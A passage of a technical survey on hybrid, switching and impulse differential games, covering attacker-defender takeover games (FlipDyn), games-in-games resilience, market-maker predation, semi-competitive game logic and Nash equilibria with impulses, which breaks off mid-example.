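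An impulse game works the same way, except that a player incurs a cost for moving the state rather than the mode. If the controller can move x to x + z at a cost c(z), then V(x) ≤ min_z [V(x + z) + c(z)]. In the two-mode example, the controller's jump from A to B changes both the state and the mode, at a cost of one unit of distance.

### Why no cycle may be free

A game with no continuous state shows what the switching costs have to rule out. Each player has a switch with two positions. The controller pays 1 per second while the positions match and nothing while they differ. With three seconds remaining, let M be the value when the positions match and N the value when they differ. The ceiling gives M ≤ N + c and the floor gives N ≥ M − e, so M − N cannot exceed either player's switching cost.

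| Controller's cost c | Adversary's cost e | M | N | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | If the positions match, the controller switches once and the adversary does not reply |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | If the positions differ, the adversary switches once and the controller does not reply |

The player with the lower switching cost wins. In the first row, the adversary could restore the match at a cost of 2, but the controller would undo this at a cost of 1, so the adversary's switch is not worthwhile.

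If both costs are 1, the two pairs of values in the table both satisfy every condition, and so do others between them, so the equations no longer determine the value. This happens because the players can switch alternately four times, which returns both switches to their original positions, takes no time, and has a net cost of 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0. The costs must therefore be set so that the payments around a cycle of modes never sum to zero. A cycle that one player can complete alone must cost that player something, or it would allow Zeno behaviour.

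If switching is free for both players, whoever moves last decides whether the positions match. The game then has no value unless the players randomise, for the same reason that the Isaacs condition fails when each player wants to see the other's input first.

### When a switching game has a value

Around 1990, Jiongmin Yong studied games in which both players switch, over finite and infinite durations, and later studied games in which one player uses impulses and the other steers. Restricting how freely the players may switch was one way to make the solution unique, but Yong considered the restriction unnatural. *Differential game with switching controls on Hilbert space* makes the same objection and, when there is no switching cost, replaces the restriction with an Isaacs-type condition. That condition excludes the matching game, where it matters who moves last. The paper allows infinite-dimensional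 states, such as the temperature along a rod.

Random disturbances add a second-order term to G. Tang and Hou (2007), in *Switching Games of Stochastic Differential Systems*, proved that a two-player zero-sum switching game still has a value with these disturbances. They combined dynamic programming, which splits a play into a short first part and the rest, with viscosity solutions. *Zero-sum Switching Game, Systems of Reflected Backward SDEs and Parabolic PDEs* (2020) gives the value from each starting mode in two ways, through a system of partial differential equations with floors and ceilings like those above and through a system of backward stochastic equations, which are solved backward from the known payoff at the end to the present.

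Perninge (2024) proved that, for impulse games, the equation with both a floor and a ceiling has exactly one viscosity solution. The result allows every coefficient to depend on the state and does not need the monotonicity conditions that most earlier work assumed. The proof approximates the equation by a sequence of impulse games in which one player may randomise. It follows that the original game has a value. These results all concern players with opposite objectives, and impulse games in which each player has its own objective need different conditions.

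In some of these games, only the controller can switch. In *Robust optimal switching control*, Ball, Chudoung and Day add a cost for each switch and look for a control law that limits the effect of a continuously acting disturbance. They use storage functions, which bound the future cost from each state and mode, and the smallest of these equals the lower value of the game. In one dimension, they construct the solution geometrically.

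Existence theorems provide little guidance on how to play. A designer still has to solve one equation for each pair of switch positions, on grids whose size limits all Hamilton-Jacobi methods.

### Fighting over a plant's input

A game in discrete time with only two modes is much easier to solve. Banik and Bopardikar (2022), in *FlipDyn*, consider an attacker who has broken into a control system between the controller and the actuator. At every step, only one player controls the input. The name comes from FlipIt, a security game in which a defender and an attacker compete for a static shared resource such as a cloud server. In FlipDyn, they compete for a system whose state changes over time.

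The mode α is 0 if the controller holds the input and 1 if the adversary does. The next state is f⁰(x) when α = 0 and f¹(x) when α = 1. At each step both players choose whether to make a takeover move, which costs the controller d(x) and the adversary a(x). If only one player moves, that player holds the input next. If both move or neither does, the current holder keeps it. The holder can therefore block a takeover by moving too.

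Let v⁰ be the cost still to come if the controller holds the input next, and v¹ the cost if the adversary does. When the controller holds the input now, the choice is a 2-by-2 game:

| | Adversary stays idle | Adversary moves |
|---|---|---|
| Controller stays idle | v⁰ | v¹ − a |
| Controller moves | v⁰ + d | v⁰ + d − a |

When the adversary holds the input, v¹ replaces v⁰ in the top left and bottom right cells, where the input doesn't change hands.

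Let Δ = v¹ − v⁰, the amount that is at stake. If Δ is larger than both a and d, no pair of fixed choices is stable. An idle controller invites an attack, an attack makes it worth defending, a defended input isn't worth attacking, and without attacks the defence is a waste. The players must therefore choose at random, with probabilities that leave the opponent indifferent:

- An attack gains Δ if the controller is idle and costs a, so the controller stays idle with probability a/Δ.
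- A defence saves Δ if the adversary attacks and costs d, so the adversary attacks with probability d/Δ.

Each player's probability depends on the opponent's cost. The cheaper it is to attack, the more often the controller has to defend. Adding the cost g(x) of the current state gives the values

V⁰ = g + v⁰ + d − ad/Δ,  V¹ = g + v¹ − a + ad/Δ.

Working backward from the last step solves the game exactly for any costs if there are finitely many states.

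When the adversary holds the input, the roles reverse, so the controller tries to take it back with probability a/Δ and the adversary leaves it undefended with probability d/Δ. The input therefore changes hands with probability ad/Δ² in both modes, and over a long game in which a takeover keeps a fair chance of success, each player holds it about half the time. In simulations with a two-dimensional plant, Banik and Bopardikar gave the adversary the input at step 10 and found that the average over 500 runs moved back towards the controller. These formulas suggest that such an average settles near one half and does not recover fully.

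### One dimension and more

With linear dynamics and quadratic costs in one dimension, every entry of the matrix is a multiple of x². The factor x² cancels from the probabilities, so the players can compute them before play begins. The values are V⁰ = p⁰x² and V¹ = p¹x², so only p⁰ and p¹ need updating at each step.

In one test with a horizon of 50 steps, the adversary applied no input after taking over. If the plant's state shrinks by 1 per cent per step without input, p⁰ and p¹ level off as the horizon lengthens. If it grows by 10 per cent per step, p¹ grows without limit. Then Δ also grows without limit, a/Δ and d/Δ tend to zero, and the controller always defends when it holds the input, while the adversary never attacks.

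When x has several dimensions, ad/Δ is a ratio of quadratic expressions in x and is not itself quadratic. Banik and Bopardikar replace it with a quadratic expression that is never smaller, provided that both takeover costs are multiples of the squared length of x. Each step then underestimates V⁰ and overestimates V¹. The published theorem reverses these two inequalities. A computer can update this approximation using only matrices.

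### Choosing the control laws as well

The first version fixes both players' control laws in advance, so the players choose only when to take over. *FlipDyn with Control* (Banik and Bopardikar, 2023) also optimises the laws and penalises the players for using their inputs. It adds the cases where Δ is too small for mixed strategies, which the first paper had ruled out. If the controller holds the input and Δ is no larger than d, defending isn't worthwhile, so the controller stays idle. The adversary then takes over for certain if Δ exceeds a, and otherwise stays idle too.

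In one dimension, the plant is x_{k+1} = Ex + Bu when the controller holds the input and Ex + Hw when the adversary does, with control costs Mu² and Nw². When the players mix, the best laws are linear:

u = −(1 − η²)Bp⁰E x / (M + (1 − η²)B²p⁰),  w = (1 − η²)Hp¹E x / (N − (1 − η²)H²p¹),

where η² = ad/Δ², with the factors of x² cancelled. This is exactly the probability that the input changes hands. Each player thus uses the ordinary optimal law with the future weighted by the chance of still holding the input, because an input that never reaches the plant is wasted effort. Δ depends on the laws and the laws depend on η, so a program has to search for the η at which they agree.

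The paper's numerical example uses E = 0.85, B = H = 0.1, M = 0.65, N = 0.39, takeover costs d = 0.45 and a = 0.25, and a horizon of 20 steps. The state cost per step is x² when the controller holds the input and 1.56x² when the adversary does. The last decision goes as follows, with all costs in units of x².

1. The two laws agree at η = 0.733, so the chance of a change of hands is 0.54.
2. The controller's law is u = −0.060x. If it were certain to keep the input, it would push more than twice as hard, at −0.129x. The adversary's law is w = 0.160x.
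3. The next state is 0.844x under the controller and 0.866x under the adversary, so v⁰ = 0.844² = 0.712 and v¹ = 1.56 × 0.866² = 1.170. Hence Δ = 0.458, just above d.
4. The matrix is

| | Adversary stays idle | Adversary moves |
|---|---|---|
| Controller stays idle | 0.712 | 0.920 |
| Controller moves | 1.162 | 0.912 |

5. The controller stays idle with probability 0.25/0.458 = 0.55, and the adversary attacks with probability 0.45/0.458 = 0.98. The value of the matrix is 0.712 + 0.45 − 0.246 = 0.916.

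Repeating the calculation for earlier steps shows how quickly the stakes rise.

| Decisions left | Δ | Controller defends | Adversary attacks | Input changes hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 45% | 98% | 54% |
| 2 | 0.90 | 72% | 50% | 14% |
| 3 | 1.26 | 80% | 36% | 7% |

When more time is left, holding the input is worth more, so the controller defends it more often and attacks become rarer. Banik and Bopardikar find the same trend over the whole horizon.

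The smallest N for which the calculation works over 20 steps is 0.39. The adversary's problem has a finite answer only if N exceeds H²p¹, and p¹ grows with the number of steps. If E is 1 instead of 0.85, N must be at least 2.17.

In several dimensions, one η would have to fit every direction of the state, and Banik and Bopardikar report that this seldom happens. They use two values that bracket Δ, which gives approximate strategies and quadratic approximations to the values. Both papers also assume the players always know who holds the input, which removes the stealth from FlipIt. An operator who can't tell that an attacker has taken over would not know which column of probabilities to use. Banik and Bopardikar leave hidden takeovers, noise, and games with more than two modes to future work.

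### Switches at random times

Equipment failures and changes in market conditions happen at times that nobody chooses. The standard model is a Markov chain, in which the mode changes from i to j at a rate μᵢⱼ: over a short time δ, the probability of the switch is about μᵢⱼδ. The HJI equation for mode i then gains the term

Σⱼ μᵢⱼ (Vⱼ − Vᵢ),

which is the expected rate of change in value due to switches. A player in a good mode thus already pays for the risk of a bad one.

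Luo, Li and colleagues (2023) study a general system of this kind in *Stochastic representation for solutions of a system of coupled HJB-Isaacs equations*. The equation for each mode may depend on the values in all the others, and the state may also jump at random. They construct a game in which an auxiliary Markov chain moves between the modes, and prove that the game's lower value function solves the system. Under the Isaacs condition, the game has a value.

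The pair of linear modes from the saddle-point examples, with the same costs, shows the effect of the rate. Suppose that the system leaves the unstable mode, x' = x + u + d, at rate μ and never returns. In the stable mode V = 0.4481x² as before, and in the unstable mode V = Px², where over a long horizon P solves

1 + 2P − 0.517P² + μ(0.4481 − P) = 0.

From x = 2, the value is 17.27 if the switch never happens, 11.60 if the switching rate μ is 1 per second, and 7.66 if μ is 2. A switch after exactly one second gave 12.15. An adversary who could halve the rate from 2 to 1 would gain 3.94 without acting on x directly.

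### A game that sets the rates

Letting players choose the rates turns this into a game with two layers. In 2015 Quanyan Zhu and Tamer Başar described it as a "games-in-games" principle for control systems that must withstand both physical disturbances and cyberattacks. An earlier version, *A Dynamic Game–Theoretic Approach to Resilient Control System Design for Cascading Failures*, combines a game over cyber security policy with a game over robust controller design. It applies this approach to failures that spread through an industrial control system, and derives coupled optimality conditions for linear dynamics with quadratic costs.

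*A Games-in-Games Paradigm for Strategic Hybrid Jump-Diffusions* (Pan and Zhu, 2025) extends the idea to systems with random noise and jumps. Within each mode, a controller u plays an inner game against a disturbance d. In an outer game, a stabiliser and an attacker change the switching rates by choosing probabilities over a finite list of actions. The outer players commit first, knowing how the inner players will respond.

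In the linear-quadratic case, mode i has the dynamics

dx = (Aᵢx + Bᵢu + Dᵢd) dt + noise

and the running cost ½(xᵀQᵢx + uᵀRᵢu − dᵀSᵢd). The inner value is ½xᵀPᵢx plus a term that depends only on time and mode. The matrices Pᵢ solve coupled Riccati equations:

−Pᵢ' = Qᵢ + AᵢᵀPᵢ + PᵢAᵢ − Pᵢ(BᵢRᵢ⁻¹Bᵢᵀ − DᵢSᵢ⁻¹Dᵢᵀ)Pᵢ + Σⱼ μᵢⱼ(Pⱼ − Pᵢ).

Apart from the last term, this is the Riccati equation of an ordinary linear-quadratic game. The noise affects only the part of the value that does not depend on x. The rates come from the outer game. If f is the stabiliser's vector of probabilities and g the attacker's, then

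μᵢⱼ = mᵢⱼ + fᵀΛᵢⱼg,

where mᵢⱼ is the rate without interference and the matrix Λᵢⱼ contains the change that each pair of actions causes. The outer value kᵢ depends only on the mode and the time:

−kᵢ' = tr(Pᵢ) + min_f max_g { Σⱼ μᵢⱼ(kⱼ − kᵢ) + τ₁ Σ f log f − τ₂ Σ g log g }.

Here tr(Pᵢ), the sum of the diagonal entries of Pᵢ, measures how dangerous mode i is for the inner controller. The two logarithmic terms, with small positive weights τ₁ and τ₂, penalise strategies that put nearly all the probability on one action. Without them, the outer game still has a unique value at each instant, but it may have several saddle points with different switching rates, which would leave the inner equations undetermined.

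A program can solve the whole system in one backward sweep. At the final time, P is known and every kᵢ is zero. At each step back, the current differences kⱼ − kᵢ determine the outer strategies, which set the rates used to compute the next values of P and k. Pan and Zhu prove that a unique solution exists over the whole horizon if the controller outweighs the disturbance in every mode, meaning that BᵢRᵢ⁻¹Bᵢᵀ − DᵢSᵢ⁻¹Dᵢᵀ has no negative eigenvalues. Otherwise P may become infinite before the sweep reaches the start.

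With fixed rates and no disturbance, the Riccati equations reduce to known ones for linear systems with random modes. In related design methods, a single designer picks the rates, while here two opponents compete to set them. A limitation of the simplification is that the outer players' objective is based on tr(Pᵢ) over time rather than the inner game's actual cost. Their strategies also do not depend on x, so the attacker can't wait until the plant is in a vulnerable state, as an adversary could in the two-mode example.

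### A market maker under attack

Pan and Zhu's case study is about a market maker, who quotes prices for both buying and selling Bitcoin and earns the difference, called the spread. The market maker risks losing money on its inventory q if the price moves the wrong way. A predator, the inner adversary, sees q and pushes the price against it. The market switches between a stable and a volatile mode, and the outer players influence how often it switches.

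The predator chooses a price drift w to minimise γqw + w²/(2ξ), where γ is the market maker's aversion to risk and ξ is larger the more cheaply the predator can move the price. The best choice is w = −ξγq, so the price falls when the market maker holds a lot and rises when it is short. Ordinary volatility σᵢ costs the market maker ½γσᵢ²q² per unit of time, and the predator adds ½ξγ²q². The total is

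½γ(σᵢ² + ξγ)q²,

which is the cost of trading in a more volatile market without a predator. A market maker can therefore use the standard pricing formula with σᵢ² + ξγ in place of σᵢ². It also follows that price data alone cannot separate predation from volatility.

Pan and Zhu estimated the modes from one week of Bitcoin prices in December 2025. Annual volatility was 23 per cent in the stable mode and 70.5 per cent in the volatile one. The switching rates were 1.49 per day out of the stable mode and 6.17 per day out of the volatile one. With ξγ = 0.2, the predator raises effective volatility to about 50 per cent in the stable mode and 83 per cent in the volatile one.

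The outer game affects the market maker's prices through the expected variance over the time τ ahead. Starting in the stable mode, the average variance is roughly σ₀² + ½μ(σ₁² − σ₀²)τ. Ignoring the predator, the risk of a switch over the next two hours raises the volatility to plan for from 23 to about 28 per cent. If an attacker doubled the switching rate, it would be about 33 per cent. The market maker should therefore widen its spread before any switch happens. When effort has a quadratic cost, the attacker's and the stabiliser's efforts are both proportional to how much worse the other mode would be.

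Pan and Zhu simulated a market maker who allows for the predator and one who uses the standard formula, with 800 paired runs in each of four market conditions. The one who allowed for the predator made 55 to 86 per cent more profit on average and did better in 83 to 88 per cent of pairs. The gain grew with the predator's strength, from 44 per cent at ξγ = 0.1 to 331 per cent at 0.8. The gain shrank from 98 to 48 per cent as the volatile mode went from 1.5 to 6 times as volatile as the stable one, because the fixed correction then matters less.

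These gains come entirely from the inner game. The simulations set both outer players' actions to zero, and the quotes depend only on the current mode, so the results don't test the contest over the rates or the early widening of the spread. The simulated predator also behaves exactly as the adjusted strategy assumes. Pan and Zhu had only seven days of prices, so they varied the model's parameters instead of testing on separate calm and turbulent periods.

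Pan and Zhu call the general two-layer scheme a template because each layer needs its own Isaacs condition, which must be checked for every new model outside the special cases they solve. The theory also requires the controller to know the current mode. They leave to later work the case where the controller has to infer the mode from noisy data, as a real market maker does.

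## Players with partly shared goals

In the ACAS X proofs, the pilot has to allow for an intruder that climbs as hard as possible to cause a collision, but a real intruder's pilot also wants to avoid one. Butte and Platzer (2025), in *Semi-Competitive Differential Game Logic*, argue that a zero-sum model of such an encounter is safe but needlessly conservative. It is safe because a strategy that works against the worst the other pilot could do also works if that pilot helps.

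To see the cost, suppose two aircraft fly towards each other at the same height and must be 100 feet apart vertically when they pass. Each can climb or descend at up to 1,500 feet per minute, which is 25 feet per second. Ignoring the time it takes to reach that speed, one pilot who climbs at full speed gets these results:

| What the other pilot does | Time until the aircraft are 100 feet apart |
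|---|---|
| Copies every change of height | Never |
| Flies level | 4 seconds |
| Descends at full speed | 2 seconds |

A zero-sum analysis has to assume the first row, so it yields no safe distance. The opposite extreme treats both aircraft as one centrally controlled system, which Butte and Platzer consider infeasible for large numbers of aircraft.

### Helping when it costs nothing

Semi-competitive dGL keeps the seven kinds of game in dGL but gives each player a separate goal. The formula ⟨α⟩(P, Q) means that Angel can achieve P in the game α, knowing that Demon wants Q. The formula [α](P, Q) means that Demon can achieve Q, knowing that Angel wants P. Both players follow the same rule whenever they have a choice:

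- A player who can still win picks an option that wins.
- If several options win, the player picks one that lets the other player win too.
- A player who can no longer win does not help the other.

In the example of Butte and Platzer, two crews are stocking their aircraft on the ground. Angel needs exactly 3 litres of orange juice, which Demon has, and Demon needs exactly 5 litres of tomato juice, which Angel has. She pours first, then he does:

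o = 0 ∧ t = 0 → ⟨t' = 1; (o' = 1)ᵈ⟩ (o = 3, t = 5).

If t = 5 when Demon's turn comes, he has won whatever he does next, so he stops pouring at o = 3 and Angel wins too. If t has any other value, he has lost, and Angel cannot count on him to stop there. She therefore pours exactly 5 litres. In ordinary dGL she would lose, because Demon would stop at the wrong amount on purpose. She could also lose if she didn't care how much she poured for him.

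Both players win from o = t = 0, so their winning regions overlap, which cannot happen in ordinary dGL. In some other states, neither player can win. If Demon's tank already holds 6 litres, he has lost, and Angel cannot make him pour the right amount.

The helping rule also prevents a player from going from winning to losing when goals only become easier. Suppose Demon chooses between x := 0 and x := 1, and both players want x = 1. Angel wins because Demon picks 1 to reach his own goal. If Demon's goal were relaxed so that any result satisfied him, and he picked at random, Angel could lose even though neither goal had become harder. Under the helping rule, Demon still picks 1 because it helps Angel.

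Butte and Platzer prove that Angel can win from a state exactly when she can win against a hostile Demon or could reach both players' goals at once if she made all the choices herself. The same holds for Demon. Players can therefore decide at the start whether to cooperate or compete. Each semi-competitive formula is equivalent to two dGL formulas joined by "or", but proving it directly saves work because the proof splits into these two cases only where necessary. In the juice example, it splits in the second-to-last step.

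### When each pilot leaves it to the other

Knowing that the other player shares a goal can cause an accident. Suppose either pilot could prevent a collision by changing height, but both would rather not. Each knows the other doesn't want to crash. If each checks only their own safety and assumes the other will give way, both checks succeed and the aircraft collide. Butte and Platzer designed their logic to avoid this mistake. Each formula states both players' goals for a single game, in which each choice belongs to one of the players, so the pilots cannot rely on different courses of events.

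Whether both players can win depends on how the designer writes their goals. In one example, two pilots, Angel and Demon, each choose whether to change height, and Angel chooses first. If both want only to avoid a collision, both can win, because Demon sees Angel's choice and changes height if she has not. If each also wants to keep their own height, no play satisfies both. Neither can then force a win alone, so an attempt to prove safety for either pilot correctly fails.

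This example also shows two limits of the logic. Like ordinary dGL, it has no simultaneous choices, although real pilots may decide at the same moment. And a player either meets a goal or misses it, so the logic can't express that a pilot who can no longer keep their height would still much rather give way than crash. Players who fail to cooperate when they should would need to agree explicitly to do so. Butte and Platzer leave this case to future work.

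### Coalitions of two against one

If both players in a two-player game cooperate, no opponent remains and the game becomes an ordinary hybrid system. With three players, two can cooperate against the third. In *Three-player Differential Game Logic* (July 2026), Butte and Platzer number the players 1, 2 and 3 and label each choice with the player who makes it.

A coalition is any non-empty set of players, so three players can form seven coalitions. A coalition wins if all its members achieve their goals at once. In a formula, Ξ(P₁, P₂, P₃) stands for this combined goal, where Pᵢ is the goal of player i. For example, the combined goal of the coalition {1, 2} is P₁ ∧ P₂. For a set C of coalitions, ◇C means that at least one coalition in C can win, and □C means that all of them can. The logic assumes that players outside a coalition may oppose it as strongly as they can.

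In the example, a car driver (player 1) and a motorcyclist (player 3) have run out of petrol. The filling station has 5 litres left, just enough for one of them to reach the next town. The attendant (player 2) doesn't mind who gets it, and chooses which tank to fill and when to stop. If c and m are the amounts of petrol in the car and the motorcycle, the players' goals are Ξ(c = 5, true, m = 5). The question is whether a coalition that includes the driver can win.

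| Coalition | What it needs | Can it win? |
|---|---|---|
| {1} | 5 litres in the car | No, the attendant may fill the motorcycle |
| {1, 2} | 5 litres in the car | Yes |
| {1, 3} | 5 litres in both | No, neither member controls the pump |
| {1, 2, 3} | 5 litres in both | No, the attendant can fill only one tank |

So the formula with ◇ is true and the formula with □ is false. (The published list of the driver's coalitions omits {1, 3}, which does not change either answer.)

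Butte and Platzer prove that every formula about three players has an equivalent in two-player dGL. For a fixed coalition, the translation gives its members' choices to Angel and everyone else's to Demon. It turns ◇C into dGL formulas joined by "or", and □C into dGL formulas joined by "and". In the translation from dGL to the three-player logic, players 1 and 2 together stand for Angel and player 3 for Demon. A formula is provable in one logic exactly when its translation is provable in the other, so the three-player logic is relatively complete, as dGL is.

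The equivalence is surprising because a third player makes coalitions possible, and von Neumann and Morgenstern identified coalitions as what makes three-player games hard. The translation works because one dGL formula can combine claims about several two-player games, even though no single two-player game represents the filling station. The equivalence is therefore between the logics, not between individual games.

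The theorem does not predict which coalition will form. The attendant could also win with the motorcyclist, and the formula does not determine who gets the petrol. The driver can't offer to pay more, because the games have no transferable payoffs. A coalition also can't count on help from an outsider, even when helping would serve the outsider's own goal. The coalition stays the same within one game, but that game's goal may be a formula about a further game, which can have a different coalition. Butte and Platzer have not yet implemented the logic in a theorem prover, applied it to case studies or extended it to more players.

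### Nash equilibrium with jumps

When each player wants to minimize their own cost, and not only to reach a goal, the counterpart of a saddle point is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can lower their own cost by deviating alone. Each player needs a separate value function because one player's loss is not necessarily the other's gain.

Sadana, Reddy and Zaccour (2021), in *Feedback Nash Equilibria in Differential Games with Impulse Control*, study games in which one player steers the state continuously and the other makes it jump. Their example is a firm that continuously decides how much to produce and a regulator that occasionally changes the cap on emissions. The firm steers the state x by choosing u in x' = f(x, u). The regulator may add ξ to x at any moment, which costs the regulator b₂(ξ) ≥ μ > 0 and the firm b₁(ξ). The running costs are h₁ for the firm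 and h₂ for the regulator, and each player also has a terminal cost.

Their verification theorem starts from two functions of time and state, V₁ for the firm and V₂ for the regulator, which equal the terminal costs at the end. Let R be the lowest cost the regulator can achieve by jumping now, the minimum over ξ of V₂(x + ξ) + b₂(ξ). The conditions are:

1. While the regulator waits, ∂V₁/∂t + min_u [h₁ + ∇V₁·f] = 0.
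2. When the regulator jumps, V₁ just before equals V₁ just after plus b₁.
3. Everywhere, V₂ ≤ R and ∂V₂/∂t + h₂ + ∇V₂·f ≥ 0, where f and h₂ use the firm's best u. At least one of the two must be an equality.

If these conditions and some regularity assumptions hold, the firm's minimising u and the regulator's rule "jump when V₂ = R" form a Nash equilibrium, and V₁ and V₂ are the players' costs. Condition 3 is the ceiling from the switching games, and there is no floor because only the regulator can jump. As for a saddle point, the proof fixes one player's strategy and adds up the other's costs along the play, but it does so once for each value function.

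Zeno behaviour cannot occur because every jump costs at least μ. In a game of length T, if the regulator's running cost never exceeds H in absolute value and its terminal cost never exceeds S, the regulator jumps at most 2(TH + S)/μ times, rounded up.

### A firm and a regulator with different targets

In a worked model by Sadana and colleagues, x' = 0.1x − 0.3u and the game lasts one unit of time. One player, again called the firm, wants x near 2.5, and the other, the regulator, wants it near 5. The firm's cost is ½(x − 2.5)² + ½u² per unit of time, plus 2 for each unit by which the regulator moves x. The regulator's cost is 2(x − 5)² per unit of time, plus 2 + 3ξ each time it raises x by ξ and 5 + 3ξ each time it lowers x by ξ. The terminal costs are ½(x − 2.5)² for the firm and ½(x − 5)² for the regulator.

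Their formulas give the regulator's rule at each moment:

| Time | Raises x if it is at or below | To | Lowers x if it is at or above | To |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.38 | 4.30 | 7.03 | 5.57 |
| Halfway | 2.76 | 3.92 | 7.79 | 5.95 |
| Just before the end | 0 | 2 | 11.16 | 8 |

The regulator never moves x all the way to 5, because it stops when moving x one more unit would save less than the 3 it costs. Because of the fixed costs of 2 and 5, it waits to act until x is well past the point it would move x to. As the end approaches, there is less time for the savings from a jump to cover its cost, so the regulator tolerates larger deviations.

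The published strategies may not be an equilibrium when x starts just below the initial threshold of 7.03. By the same formulas, the firm's cost is about 23 from just below the threshold and about 14 from just above it, because above it the regulator moves x closer to the firm's target. The firm could therefore save about 9 by pushing x over the threshold. The threshold is rising at about 0.87 per unit of time, so the firm would need u below about −0.6 for a moment. The published example gives no limits on u, and if the firm can steer that hard, the strategies are not an equilibrium from such a start. The proof of the theorem needs condition 2 to hold as the state approaches the threshold, but V₁ drops suddenly there.

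### Why several equilibria can coexist

In *Nonzero-sum stochastic differential games with impulse controls*, Aïd, Basei and colleagues (2016) avoid this problem by requiring each player's value function to be continuous at the other's threshold. Both players make jumps. In the main example, two central banks push an exchange rate x that otherwise moves at random. Bank 1 earns x − s₁ per unit of time and bank 2 earns s₂ − x, where s₁ < s₂. Intervening costs a bank money and may benefit the other bank. This benefit must not exceed the cost, or the banks could make unlimited gains by taking turns to intervene.

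Suppose the volatility is 1, the discount rate is 0.5, and each intervention costs 1 whatever its size and gives the other bank nothing. The formulas of Aïd and colleagues then give an equilibrium for every number k:

- Bank 1 acts when x falls to k − 1.41, and raises it to k + 0.63.
- Bank 2 acts when x rises to k + 1.41, and lowers it to k − 0.63.

There are infinitely many equilibria because the payoffs are linear. Raising all exchange rates by 1 adds 1 per unit of time to bank 1's earnings and takes 1 from bank 2's, whatever the banks do. The random movements and the costs don't depend on the level of x. This constant gain or loss doesn't change which strategy is best, so two rules that are best replies to each other remain so when both shift by the same amount. The banks do care which equilibrium they are in. If the starting rate shifts too, each unit added to k raises bank 1's payoff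 by 2 and lowers bank 2's by 2.

Unlike the saddle points of a zero-sum game, the equilibria here can have different values, and a strategy from one may not work against a strategy from another. Suppose bank 1 follows the rule for k = 5 and bank 2 the rule for k = 0. Bank 1 raises x to 5.63, which is above bank 2's threshold of 1.41. Bank 2 lowers it to −0.63, which is below bank 1's threshold of 3.59. The two would go on intervening forever without any time passing. Aïd and colleagues rule out such pairs of strategies in their definition of the game, but this does not help the banks agree on k.

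Campi and De Santis (2019), in *Nonzero-sum stochastic differential games between an impulse controller and a stopper*, analyse a game in which one player can make the state jump and the other can end the game. They find two types of threshold equilibrium. In one the players never act at the same time, and in the other the first player's jump induces the second to end the game.

### Thresholds announced in advance

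A regulator could publish a timetable at the start, with the date and size of every change to the cap. This is an open-loop strategy, which depends only on time and the starting state. The regulator could instead follow a feedback rule like the one in the table, which depends on the current time and state. The firm behaves differently in each case because it cannot affect a timetable, but under a feedback rule its steering can bring a jump forward or delay it, as in the zero-sum linear game that switched modes when x fell to 1.

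Sadana and colleagues report that in games linear in the state, the open-loop and feedback equilibria coincide if both players only control the state continuously, but not if one of them makes it jump. They prefer feedback equilibria because an open-loop plan, which sets actions in advance, is an equilibrium only as long as the state follows its predicted path. After an unexpected disturbance, the players may want to abandon the rest of the plan. Their feedback strategies remain an equilibrium from any later time and state, a property called strong time consistency.

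An announced threshold can fail even without a disturbance. Suppose the regulator in the worked model promises at the start to raise x whenever it falls to 3.38. If x is 3 halfway through, the regulator has promised to raise it but would now do better to wait, because its best threshold has dropped to 2.76. A firm that can work this out will ignore the promise unless something binds the regulator to it.

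When both players can switch, each must consider how the other will respond. In *Stochastic Switching Games* (2018), two players jointly control the regime of a market by choosing when to switch it. A player's strategy sets a switching time for each round, and that time can depend on the market's random movements and on all earlier switches.

*Piecewise closed-loop equilibria in differential games with regime switching strategies* (Long, Prieur and colleagues, 2017) studies players who both steer a shared state and choose when to change regime. The first to switch must consider how switching will change the other's behaviour. An earlier version of the paper applies this to adopting a new technology when switching has no direct cost. A single decision-maker would adopt it immediately, but in the game the first player to adopt does so only after a finite delay.

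## Why equilibrium analysis and control design do not yet fit together

A saddle point or a Nash equilibrium guarantees that no player can do better by changing strategy alone. A control designer wants other guarantees, for example that the state settles where it should and that the controller copes with an opponent who behaves unexpectedly. Zhu and Başar's *Revisiting Game-Theoretic Control in Socio-Technical Networks* (2024) describes game theory as starting from individual agents and working up, and control theory as starting from goals for the whole system and working down. One example it gives is the Braess paradox, in which a new road makes congestion worse because each driver picks the route that suits them best. For hybrid games, Leudo and Sanfelice write that the tools for designing algorithms are "not fully developed".

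### Equilibria that do not stabilise

Suppose x' = x + u + d, with running cost u² − 4d² and no terminal cost. If neither player acts, the cost is 0. Acting alone, the controller could only raise the cost and the adversary could only lower it, so u = d = 0 is a saddle point. With these inputs, any nonzero x doubles every 0.69 seconds, and neither player has a reason to stop the growth because the cost does not depend on x.

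Adding x² to the running cost fixes this. With V = Px², the flow condition becomes

1 + 2P − 0.75P² = 0,

and its positive solution is P ≈ 3.10. The equilibrium inputs are then u = −3.10x and d = 0.77x, which give x' = −1.32x. The equation also has a negative solution, P ≈ −0.43, for which x' = +1.32x. A function V can therefore satisfy the flow condition even though the strategies it produces drive the state away.

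Leudo and Sanfelice prove a theorem on when a saddle point also stabilises a hybrid system. Let A be the set where the designer wants the state to settle, such as x = 0. When both players follow the equilibrium, V falls by exactly the costs incurred, so it can act as a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from A that decreases along every play. States that start near A then stay near it, and every play that continues forever converges to A, if the equilibrium costs meet one of these conditions:

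- Flows and jumps both have a positive cost outside A and no cost on it. In two variants, a lower bound that grows with the distance from A replaces this requirement for one of the two costs.
- Flows cost nothing, jumps have a positive cost outside A, and jumps keep happening.
- Jumps cost nothing, flows have a positive cost outside A, and time keeps passing, which excludes Zeno plays.
- V may rise during flows or at jumps, as long as its falls outweigh its rises at an exponential rate.

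V must also be positive outside A, which rules out the solution P ≈ −0.43. This condition is only implicit in the printed theorem, but Leudo and Sanfelice check it in their examples.

The bouncing ball meets the second condition, since its flight costs nothing and it always lands again. To see why jumps must keep happening, suppose x stays constant between jumps and each jump halves x at a cost of ¾x². If the terminal cost is x², then V = x² satisfies the flow and jump conditions, but x gets no closer to 0 in a play that never jumps.

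The designer can add x² to the cost when the designer writes the cost, but not when the costs describe the players' own aims. *Bridging Finite and Infinite-Horizon Nash Equilibria in Linear Quadratic Games* (2025) quotes a known result for linear games of this kind in discrete time. A set of linear rules that solves the equilibrium equations is a Nash equilibrium and stabilises the system if, while the others keep to their rules, each player can stabilise the system and any motion that does not die out affects that player's cost. The game with cost u² − 4d² fails the second condition.

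### When both players jump at once

In the next game, x changes only at jumps, which happen once a second. At each jump, both players call heads or tails at the same time. If the calls match, x rises by 1, and otherwise it falls by 1. The controller wants x to be low.

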